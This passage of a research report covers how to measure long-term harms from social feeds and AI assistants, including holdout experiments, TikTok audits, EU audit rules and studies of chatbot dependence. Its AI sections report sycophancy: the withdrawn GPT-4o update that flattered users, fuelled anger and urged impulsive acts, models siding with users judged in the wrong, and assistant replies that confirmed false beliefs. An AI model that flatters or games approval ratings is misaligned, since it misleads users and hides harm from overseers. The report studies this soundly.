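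Outcomes also settled at different speeds. In a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, listening took over a year to stabilise while subscriptions took less than six months, according to *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*. In the invented feed, night use might settle within weeks while wellbeing kept falling for years. So the company should plot each measure over time and be wary of stopping while a gap is still widening.

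Pandora's data also show how inaccurate an outside team's estimate can be without random groups. In the experiment, one extra ad an hour reduced listening by 2.1%. When Goli and colleagues instead used the ordinary variation in ads within the control group, they estimated a 3.5% reduction. Adjusting for age, postcode and earlier listening, which should have made the estimate more accurate, raised it to 6.3%.

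### Freezing Netflix's recommendations

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent holdout experiment involving 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. The control group kept the recommender system as it was at the start, while the other group received every update Netflix released. The updates increased viewing and moved some of it from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles.

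Netflix had already tested each update separately, and the holdout measured their combined effect. The result is good evidence that two months of updates increased use, but the researchers did not set out to measure wellbeing. This design also cannot show which update caused an effect. In a year-long version, harm from a feature launched in the tenth month would have only two months to appear.

A more serious problem is that both groups have everything the company launched before the freeze. If the invented feed switches to its new ranking in December and the holdout begins in January, the comparison won't detect any harm from the new ranking, however long it runs. The company could still remove the ranking for a random group, but the experiment on X's algorithm suggests that removing a feature may not undo its effects.

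Outside researchers can rarely run experiments as large. In one experiment on the social network Bluesky, outside researchers tested feeds designed to show more diverse posts. The feeds changed which posts people saw more reliably than they changed people's behavior. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the researchers listed the experiment's two-month length as a limitation.

### The Knight-Georgetown proposals

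Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, propose making long holdouts compulsory. They wrote the report as a group of experts brought together by the Knight-Georgetown Institute. Under their proposals, platforms would have to:

- run holdouts of at least 12 months continuously, starting a new group each year
- freeze the holdout's version at the start, except for changes made specifically to prevent direct and immediate harm
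- compare how many users stay, what users say about their experience, and measures of wider effects such as wellbeing or conflict
- publish the combined results
- have an independent auditor check the experiment every year

The holdout should match the platform's users in age, region and activity, where the platform has that information. Moehring and colleagues also want platforms to include extra people from groups at higher risk, such as minors and the heaviest 1% of users, because an average across all users could hide harm to these groups. The auditor is needed partly because a company could make its new version look better by neglecting the old one. For example, if the company stopped retraining the models that serve the holdout, those users' recommendations would slowly get worse.

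Moehring and colleagues expect publishing the results to change what companies aim for, because they will want to show that a year of updates left users better off. This seems plausible for satisfaction but may work badly for retention, since a feed that people find hard to leave will keep more users than the version the holdout group sees. Companies would also define their own measures of wellbeing, though the proposals favour measures that outside researchers have validated.

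Twelve months is a sensible minimum, but it is no longer than Pandora's listeners took to adjust. For slower harms, a platform should keep following each year's holdout group after the next year's group starts. It would also need separate holdouts for major features, because a yearly freeze cannot test features that were already in place when it began. The Digital Services Act does not specifically require any of this, although a holdout would be one of the better ways to show that a safeguard is "effective".

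Platforms can object that long experiments take engineering work and that some users miss out on improvements. Sigerson and colleagues mention both problems, but the experts at their workshop thought that at least some long experiments were often worth it. A company also takes a risk when it commits to a year-long test, because a change that helps users in the long run can look like a failure at first. These burdens are easier to justify for a platform with 45 million users than for a small one.

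Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection to publishing results. Moehring and colleagues propose letting platforms report the combined effect of a year's changes without revealing what the changes were. Pandora reported listening as a percentage of the control group's average, which showed the effect while hiding the totals. Its agreement with the researchers also kept them from discussing what the results implied for company policy. The first version of their paper is dated April 2018, two years after the experiment ended.

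Privacy is a more serious objection. Publishing only averages protects individuals fairly well if the groups are large, but the platform still has to link people's answers about mood or sleep to records of what they watched, and some of those people would be children. It could reduce the risk by asking few questions, keeping the answers away from its advertising systems and deleting the link when the study ends.

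### When the groups affect each other

A simple comparison of two groups assumes that the version one person gets does not affect anyone else. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports an experiment on Wantedly Visit, a job-matching platform. From 10 November to 8 December 2025, the researchers assigned recruiters to different versions of the recommender and measured whether job seekers left the platform. A job seeker could in principle be exposed to recruiters from both groups, so the assumption was not guaranteed to hold.

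This kind of interference can hide an effect or exaggerate it. If people on the invented feed's new ranking send videos to friends at 1 a.m., friends in the holdout may lose sleep too, which would make the measured gap between the groups smaller than the harm. On a job site, better recommendations might help one group get interviews that the other group would otherwise have gotten. The new version would then look more effective in the experiment than it would be if everyone had it.

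A company can reduce the problem by assigning whole towns or schools instead of individuals, so that most friends get the same version. But people in the same town resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. The number of people required grows by this factor:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people studied in each town, and ρ measures how alike people in the same town are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). With 1,000 people per town and ρ = 0.01, the company needs about 11 times as many people. Detecting the invented feed's harm after one year would take 440,000 people per group, spread over 440 towns, instead of 40,000.

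A held-back control group cannot measure an effect on a whole society. If national politicians start writing angrier posts, for example, the control group sees those posts too. Launching country by country would leave some countries unaffected for a while as a comparison, but there are few countries to compare, and an election or a recession in one of them could easily hide the effect.

### People who leave, and people kept on a worse version

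About 40% of the lost listening at Pandora came from people who were no longer active. Goli and colleagues could count these people as listening for zero hours, so they kept everyone in the main comparison. The company can't fill in a wellbeing score this way for someone who deletes the invented feed, because that person may feel better or worse afterwards. It has to email or phone them to find out.

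The company also needs to choose its groups from everyone with an account. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short tests include too many very active users and can miss people who don't open the app in that time. A long experiment could have a similar problem if the company followed only the people who kept coming back.

Holdouts can also expose people to harm. In Facebook's experiment with its quality terms, users without the terms had weaker protection against clickbait for two years. Moehring and colleagues note that most people in a holdout never learn they are in one, so they cannot object.

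A holdout is easiest to defend when nobody knows which version is better, because the likely alternative is to launch the new one to everyone and learn less. In the invented feed, the holdout would protect 1% of users while the other 99% lost wellbeing. As evidence of harm grows, continuing just to get a more precise estimate becomes harder to justify. The company could decide before launch how large and how certain a gap in wellbeing would have to be for it to withdraw the new ranking.

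*Better Feeds* makes an exception for urgent safety fixes, which deals with the clearest cases, but if both groups get a fix at the same time, nobody can compare them to see whether it works. The company could instead give users the fix in random order over two or three weeks. Some users would wait a little longer, but the company could measure at least the early effects. For a fix meant to prevent suicide, even that delay would be hard to justify.

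## Testing from outside what the system does

In a *behavioural audit*, an outsider tests what a system does by using simulated or volunteer users. Outsiders can't hold some users back from an update, as a platform can, but with a few phones they can open new accounts and record what a feed shows them. Such audits can check intermediate steps between a system's design and a harm. For the invented feed, an auditor could test whether accounts that watch for longer after midnight are then shown more of the videos that keep people watching longest. An audit using simulated users could not show whether anyone slept worse.

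### Thirty accounts on TikTok

*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) reports an audit of TikTok's "For You" feed from 1 to 7 January 2026. The audit started from a risk scenario in which someone who feels low searches for help and the feed responds with videos that could make things worse. The scenario would be wrong if accounts that linger on mental health videos got no more of them than accounts that don't.

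The researchers created 30 new accounts, each with its own device profile and an American internet address. On the first day, half of them searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely" and half for phrases such as "depression help". Each account also scrolled through about 40 videos a day in one of three ways:

- *engaged* accounts watched mental health videos for 25 extra seconds and skipped the rest after about seven
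- *avoiding* accounts did the reverse
- *passive* accounts gave every video six to eight seconds

None of them liked a video or followed anyone, so accounts that made the same searches differed only in what they lingered on. Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, explain why this matters. They write what a feed shows as:

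recommendation = A(D, τ)

Here A is the algorithm, D is the data it has learned from, and τ (tau) is the user's own history. Someone who only watches dog videos will have a narrow feed even if nothing is wrong with A. An auditor can't see A or D, but accounts run in the same week are served by roughly the same versions of both. If their feeds diverge, the cause is probably the behaviour the auditor varied between them.

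A language model decided whether each video was about mental health, and later sorted those videos into potentially supportive and potentially harmful. The harmful category covers more than suicide and self-harm. Its largest parts were misleading self-diagnosis and "good vibes only" messages that dismiss real distress. These were the results for 8,727 videos:

| Accounts | Mental health videos | Potentially harmful videos |
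|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 45% | 22.5% |
| Passive | 16–20% | 16.0% |
| Avoiding | 11–13% | 10.3% |

The wording of the first search did not affect how much mental health content the engaged accounts saw, but it changed the mix. Potentially harmful videos made up 27.2% of the total after searches that expressed distress and 17.8% after searches for help.

The shares of potentially harmful videos are uncertain. Jamie and colleagues also report that 42.4% of the videos in the engaged accounts' feeds were potentially harmful. The feed supplied about 95% of all the videos, so the 42.4% and the 22.5% can't both be right if they use the same labels. In both sets of figures, the share for the engaged accounts is still well above the share for the others.

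The language model also made mistakes. When a person checked 100 of the videos, the model had caught every one about mental health, but 37% of those it flagged were about something else. It flagged a quarter of all the videos in the audit. If the check was representative, the share of unrelated videos that it wrongly flagged was:

(0.25 × 0.37) / (1 − 0.25 × 0.63) ≈ 0.11

At that rate, mental health videos would still have made up about 38% of what the engaged accounts saw, but the avoiding accounts might have seen almost none. So the audit is good evidence that lingering on these videos brings many more of them, but weak evidence for the researchers' other conclusion, that a single search has a lasting effect even on accounts that avoid the topic.

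### Why audits of the same feed give different numbers

The passive accounts are an imperfect baseline because they had also searched for mental health content. Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) describes an audit with a cleaner baseline. In July and August 2025, a researcher posing as a 13-year-old opened three TikTok accounts in France, watched each video about sadness or mental health twice, and skipped everything else. Within 20 minutes, all three feeds consisted almost entirely of mental health videos. Within three hours of use, all three had shown videos expressing suicidal thoughts.

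The researchers then replayed parts of one account's history on automated accounts and collected at least 201 new recommendations from each. Other automated accounts watched only harmless videos, to provide a baseline. When sad videos that the account had watched made up 4.9% of the replayed history, almost 13% of the new recommendations were sad videos. When they made up 7.6% of the history, the share of sad recommendations rose to 16%.

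Amnesty International treats this as evidence that TikTok multiplies sad content. But TikTok could also see from the same history that the account skipped most other videos. Sad videos made up more than 4.9% of what the account chose to watch, so the increase may partly reflect that viewing pattern. The steady rise is more informative, since it suggests that the more sad videos a user watches, the more TikTok recommends. The automated part used only 12 accounts, which Amnesty International acknowledges is a small sample.

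The Molly Rose Foundation's *Pervasive-by-design* (2025) classed a much higher share of TikTok's recommendations, 96%, as potentially harmful, but its accounts had already engaged with videos about suicide, self-harm and intense depression. The share depends heavily on how far the auditor has steered the account, and neither 13% nor 96% is an estimate of what a typical teenager sees.

TikTok did not comment on the 2025 findings before publication. When asked earlier that year what had changed since a similar audit in 2023, it listed wellbeing measures that were mostly already in place, according to Amnesty International's *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young People's Mental Health* (2025). In its 2024 risk assessment, TikTok said it aims to prevent "concentrated content" on topics such as sadness and loneliness, so it accepts that repetition can be a problem. In response to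 the Commission's "rabbit hole" finding, it said that users directly control what they see. Neither audit tests that claim, because no account used a control such as "not interested".

Even a perfect audit would not show how much exposure is dangerous. Amnesty International points out that roughly 13% of the 16,000 Instagram posts Molly Russell viewed in the last six months of her life related to suicide, depression or self-harm. That is a reason to take a 13% share seriously, but it is only one case.

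### Simulated users, real users and donated data

A simulated user does a few things very consistently. According to *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), the median real user watches about 90 videos a day, more than twice as many as the accounts in the January audit did. Real users also like, follow, share and change their minds, and most have a history longer than a week.

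Some auditors deliberately move further from typical user behaviour. *AutoLike* (2025) presents software that learns which actions will steer a feed most efficiently towards a chosen topic and mood. This kind of test can reveal a fault without showing how many users will encounter it.

Donated data from real users can help with both problems. European data protection law gives people the right to obtain copies of their data, which they can share with researchers. One earlier study used donations from 347 TikTok users to measure how often people like videos and how much of each video they watch. An auditor could use such figures to make simulated users more realistic, then check the donated histories for the pattern the simulated accounts encountered.

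Donated records have gaps, though. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) notes that TikTok's export gives links and times but not the videos. A researcher therefore loses the content when a link expires. In the French audit, TikTok's exports omitted 10–15% of the videos that the automated accounts had watched. People who volunteer their data may also differ from those who don't.

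Stravato Emes makes the more basic point that complete data would show what the system did but not how it affected people. Researchers could also ask donors about their sleep and mood, which would give them exposure and outcome data for the same people. They would still have to work out whether sad videos lowered people's mood or people in a low mood watched sad videos.

Audits also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier results reproduced poorly and stayed valid only for a short time. An auditor should therefore keep the script and rerun it, with the baseline accounts included, after each major update. If sad videos become more common for every account, the cause may be a change in what people are posting rather than in the algorithm.

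### The Act's yearly independent audits

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires a different kind of audit, in which an outside firm that the platform selects and pays must judge every year whether the platform has met its obligations. The platform has to give the firm access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions. If the firm's opinion is negative, the platform must correct the problems and report on what it did.

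The Commission's delegated regulation, which adds detail to the Act, sets out how firms should work. They must explain their methods, justify their sample sizes and reach a "reasonable level of assurance". Its definition of a test includes experiments and checks of algorithmic systems, so a firm could run a behavioural audit as part of its work.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, found that the first audits relied on more traditional checks. They compared the 2024 reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, all by the accounting firm EY, with the report on TikTok by KPMG:

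| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed ranks | EY compared recommendations before and after a change of setting | EY checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | KPMG could not get enough evidence that the settings worked all year |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | EY said YouTube identified minors with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | EY accepted the age that users state | KPMG gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of the Commission's open case |
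| Do not target ads using sensitive data | EY checked that advertisers could not select it | EY noted that contracts put responsibility on advertisers | KPMG tested whether the system blocked banned keywords |

The firms answered the same legal questions with quite different evidence. Evidence that a setting exists, for example, does not show that it changes the feed. Solarova and colleagues also noted that TikTok's auditor gave negative conclusions where it admitted it could not check something, while YouTube's gave positive conclusions on claims without published statistics. A reader who compared only the conclusions could therefore think a platform was worse when its auditor had just been more open about the limits of the audit.

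The comparison covers only the public versions of four reports, so the firms may have done more testing than those versions describe. It examines duties about settings and advertising, not the systemic risk assessments.

Solarova and colleagues want behavioural audits to supplement traditional ones, which remain necessary for things like staffing and security. In their worked example, simulated minors and adults with the same interests would use a platform for 20 days. If the minors did not get significantly fewer ads matching their interests than the adults, the auditor would conclude that the platform profiles minors. But a small test often misses a real difference, so a platform that had obeyed the law could fail the audit. A better test would give some simulated minors an interest in gaming and others an interest in fitness, and check whether each group gets more ads on its own topic.

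### What a sample of 25 can miss

The delegated regulation requires auditors to use representative samples and to minimise *detection risk*, the chance of missing a misstatement that matters. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) examines how platforms and auditors chose their samples in the first risk assessments and audits. EY explained its rule most clearly. It would check 25 items if there were more than 250 to choose from, and at least 15 more if it found a problem. KPMG gave less detail, and Deloitte mentioned mathematical models without naming them.

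If 5% of items are faulty, a random sample of 25 will contain none of them 28% of the time (0.95²⁵). With 95% confidence, a clean sample of 25 rules out only fault rates above about 11%, and the auditor would need a clean sample of about 300 to rule out rates above 1%. Twenty-five items may be enough to check that staff usually answer complaints, but they are far too few to reliably find a harm that affects one user in a hundred.

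Sekwenz and colleagues recommend choosing a sampling method to suit each risk. An auditor might sample separately by country or language, have at least two people classify each item, and report how often they agree. This works well for illegal posts, but for harmful repetition the auditor should sample whole sessions instead of single videos, because each video may be harmless on its own.

If 1% of teenagers get long runs of sad videos, a random sample of 1,000 teenagers' sessions would include about ten such cases. An auditor could learn more by taking 500 sessions from the teenagers who linger most on sad videos and 500 from everyone else, then weighting the results to match the whole population.

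Both papers describe the first round of audits, and later audits may be better. The latest risk assessments and audit reports were public by 1 December 2026, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduced a searchable library of them. Anyone can now check whether the firms have started testing how feeds behave.

### Researchers' access to platform data

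Article 40 gives independent researchers two ways to get data for studying systemic risks. Under Article 40(12), in effect since 2023, they apply to the platform for public data, such as posts. Under Article 40(4), which took full effect in October 2025, they apply through a national regulator for non-public data.

Researchers have had difficulty getting access to public data. On 24 October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta did not give researchers adequate access, EUobserver reported. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for the same reason. X had accepted only 4.7% of requests, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). The access it offered was equivalent to a service it sold to anyone for $5,000 or more a month, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh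 and Seiling, 2026).

Researchers have also sued for access to data. On 17 February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a research and advocacy group, unlimited access to its public data until the end of June to study risks before Hungary's elections. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues say the ruling confirms that researchers can sue in their own country. The group had lost an earlier case about German elections because it waited too long to sue.

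On 15 July the Commission accepted X's plan to make data access free, speed up its decisions on applications and state that eligible researchers may collect public data automatically. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, welcomed the plan but warned that the published terms are vague. No researcher in a public tracker of applications to X had received direct access. Researchers can only properly test the plan by applying again and recording what happens.

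Even where researchers have access, the data may be incomplete. Stravato Emes cites studies in which platforms' research tools left out about half of what Instagram's Explore feed showed users and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed.

Article 40(4) could be more useful for late-surfacing harms. According to KGI, internal studies suggest that Meta and TikTok have each classed millions of American minors as having "problematic" or "objectively harmful" patterns of use. With similar data for Europe, a researcher could count the teenagers who get the kind of feed an audit has found and track their use of the app over time.

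But the process is slow. Most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator decides most applications. It must assess the researcher and the project before it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can then ask for changes, and the two sides may go to mediation. Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a law firm's note written after the regulator issued guidance in February 2026, says that the regulator had not yet sent any requests.

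## Assessing AI assistants whose effects build up over months

Chat assistants are harder for outsiders to study than feeds, because the conversations are private and the harm may not be visible in any one of them. Someone could like every answer an assistant gives and still, after a year, depend on it, believe more false things or do worse at tasks they once managed alone. Most studies so far cover a single conversation or a few weeks, so an assessor has to combine their findings with what companies reveal about how they train and test their assistants.

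### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

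In this stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like those rated highly. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

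An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a company scores each answer partly on quality and partly on the chance of a thumbs-up, and training favours the answer with the higher score. An honest answer has a quality of 0.9 and a 0.6 chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering one has a quality of 0.7 and a 0.9 chance. Two teams each propose a change that adds 15 percentage points to the weight on thumbs-up:

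| Weight on thumbs-up | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (before) | 0.855 | 0.730 |
| 30% (either change alone) | 0.810 | 0.760 |
| 45% (both changes) | 0.765 | 0.790 |

If the company tested each change separately, the honest answer would win both times.

Before launch, OpenAI ran the updated model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy. The company had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good test results. It launched the update and later described this as "the wrong call".

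The A/B test was a poor check on the training because OpenAI judges such tests partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it used in the training. The company needed at least one measure that the training had not used, such as whether the model praised a bad essay more when the user claimed to have written it.

The episode is good evidence that short-run approval can hide a fault. It is weaker evidence that companies should always trust their testers, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Together, these facts were a stronger warning than the testers' doubts, and anyone who connected them could have asked for a sycophancy test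 before launch.

OpenAI said that it would make these changes:

- treat problems with behaviour, such as deception or personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

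The first change matters most because it lets a judgement about behaviour overrule favourable data on users. But these are the company's own promises, and an outsider would need records of later launches to check whether testers' doubts ever stopped a launch.

OpenAI could see from outcome data that something was wrong within two days of everyone having the update, and the full return to the old version took about 24 hours. But this model flattered people so heavily that they noticed. A slightly subtler one might have stayed in use for months. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

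### What flattery does in one conversation

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found that sycophancy was not confined to one bad update. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models still affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about things like deceiving people or forging a signature.

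Reddit's voters can be mistaken, and choosing only posts whose authors they judged to be in the wrong sets the human approval rate at zero. Any model that sometimes disagreed with the voters would therefore look sycophantic. But ordinary disagreement does not easily explain siding with the post's author half the time.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a less flattering model, over eight turns. These are the effects of the flattering version:

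| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The live chat was the most realistic setting and had the smallest effects, possibly because people already had firm views about their own quarrels. In the imagined conflicts, the comparison group read that they had been wrong. The first two rows therefore compare flattery with criticism, and can't be used to measure how much flattery affects someone who would otherwise have received no advice.

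An exploratory analysis in the 2025 preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider that person's point of view. This may be how flattery makes people less willing to apologise. A company could test this by having a model keep its supportive verdict but describe the other side fairly, then checking whether people become more willing to apologise.

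Participants rated the flattering model's answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. This gives companies an incentive to keep models flattering, whether or not anyone intends it. These results are only weak evidence of the "dependence" in the paper's title, because the researchers asked people after one conversation what they would do, and people may say they would return to an assistant simply because they find it helpful. A study would have to follow people for longer to show dependence.

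### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or any topic).

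An assessor might expect a warm voice to make people more dependent than text would. After adjusting for how long people used the chatbot, the trial found the opposite:

| Difference from text | Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4) | Emotional dependence (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice | −0.03 | −0.11 |

These effects are small. If the figures are in points on each scale, 0.04 is about a twentieth of the standard deviation in loneliness at the start.

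Adjusting for time also makes the comparison between voice and text hard to interpret. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, and people who used it longer ended up lonelier and more dependent. If the voice did cause harm, some of it may have come from making people talk for longer, and adjusting for time removes that part from the comparison. A company deciding whether to launch the voice would need to know its total effect, including any effect of the extra minutes.

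Heavy users also socialised less with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so this comparison was not randomised. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and then used the chatbot more.

On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out explanations such as holidays or the time of year. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, notes that participants first answered the questions on dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so the study could not measure any change during that week.

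The trial is most useful as a check on simple claims about design. It found no sign that an expressive voice quickly makes the average adult more dependent at about five minutes of use a day. It provides little evidence about someone who talks to a companion for three hours every night, since even its heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day.

By Lehr's rule, a simple comparison of final scores from about 327 people per version would reliably detect only differences of 0.22 standard deviations or more. Measuring people at the start helps, but a harm that builds as slowly as the invented feed's would still be far too small to detect in a month. A company with tens of millions of users could use a holdout to compare a more flattering assistant with a less flattering one for a year. With 6,400 people per group, it could detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations.

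### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

An AI company can also look for warning signs in the conversations themselves. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Anthropic's models to classify 1.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning the potential for a conversation to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

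In the most serious cases, Claude confirmed users' stories about being persecuted, or wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three kinds and appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software development.

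In addition to potential harm, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message the AI had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or misguided actions in 0.018%. They consider these figures a likely lower bound, because people who regret following an assistant's advice may never return to say so.

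The classifier is a further source of uncertainty. In over 95% of test cases, it came within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would also be within one level of every rating except "severe".

The most important result concerns users' ratings. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues compared the share of thumbs-up with the average:

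| What the conversation showed | Thumbs-up compared with average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, of any of the three kinds | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values, often with regret | Much lower |

Companies can use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but not false beliefs, because users who hold them think the assistant was right. Both Anthropic's data and the GPT-4o episode suggest that thumbs-up ratings are a bad early indicator of this kind of harm, and can even be higher when it occurs.

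Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which companies use in training to predict which answers people would prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over a user's judgement, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the best. Selecting from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones. This model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, therefore showed little preference for or against disempowering answers, although users appear to like them. A company can run this test before training an assistant, so it is an easy way to check one part of the mechanism.

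The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise seems to have coincided with new Claude models, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models, different users or greater openness about personal problems caused it. They also examined each conversation separately. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months, with their consent, to find out whether an individual becomes less able to decide things alone.

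### Doctors who got used to AI

Hospitals have better measures of lost skill than chat companies do. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is an accepted measure of quality, because higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. Some hospitals now use AI that marks possible growths on the screen.

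Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. They compared examinations without AI in the three months before and the three months after:

| Without AI | Before (795 patients) | After (648 patients) |
|---|---|---|
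| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In a letter printed alongside the one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), two other doctors suggest that the rate may have fallen because doctors wait for the AI's markings instead of searching the whole screen. Their letter cites an experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was on.

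But the study compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, lists trends over time, differences in the mix of patients, and the season as alternative explanations. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in detection remained after adjustment for age and sex. For more than a third of the patients, doctors had not recorded the reason for the examination, so the groups may have differed in ways nobody could adjust for. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall.

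Van de Sande and colleagues also question whether a drop in unaided detection is necessarily harmful. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and may pay more attention to the rest of it. Van de Sande's group thinks this becomes unsafe when a hospital doesn't preserve the skills doctors need if the AI fails, and proposes regular practice with the AI off. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for better trials.

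A longer study has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway between November 2021 and June 2025, before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. These are the shares of 5,013 examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

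| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors had a higher rate after AI, but the increase almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors. Three doctors with low rates did very few examinations in the phase after AI, so the increase may not reflect learning.

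The six experienced Norwegian doctors are the better comparison with the Polish study. In that study, exposure to AI multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 0.69. The Norwegian estimate was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a fall as large as the Polish one seems unlikely for these six doctors. But they used a different AI system, and the Norwegian measure excludes smaller growths. The Polish doctors also worked with AI on some days and without it on others, so they may have felt the lack of its markings more on days without it. Together, the studies make a large, general loss of skill less likely, but a small one remains possible.

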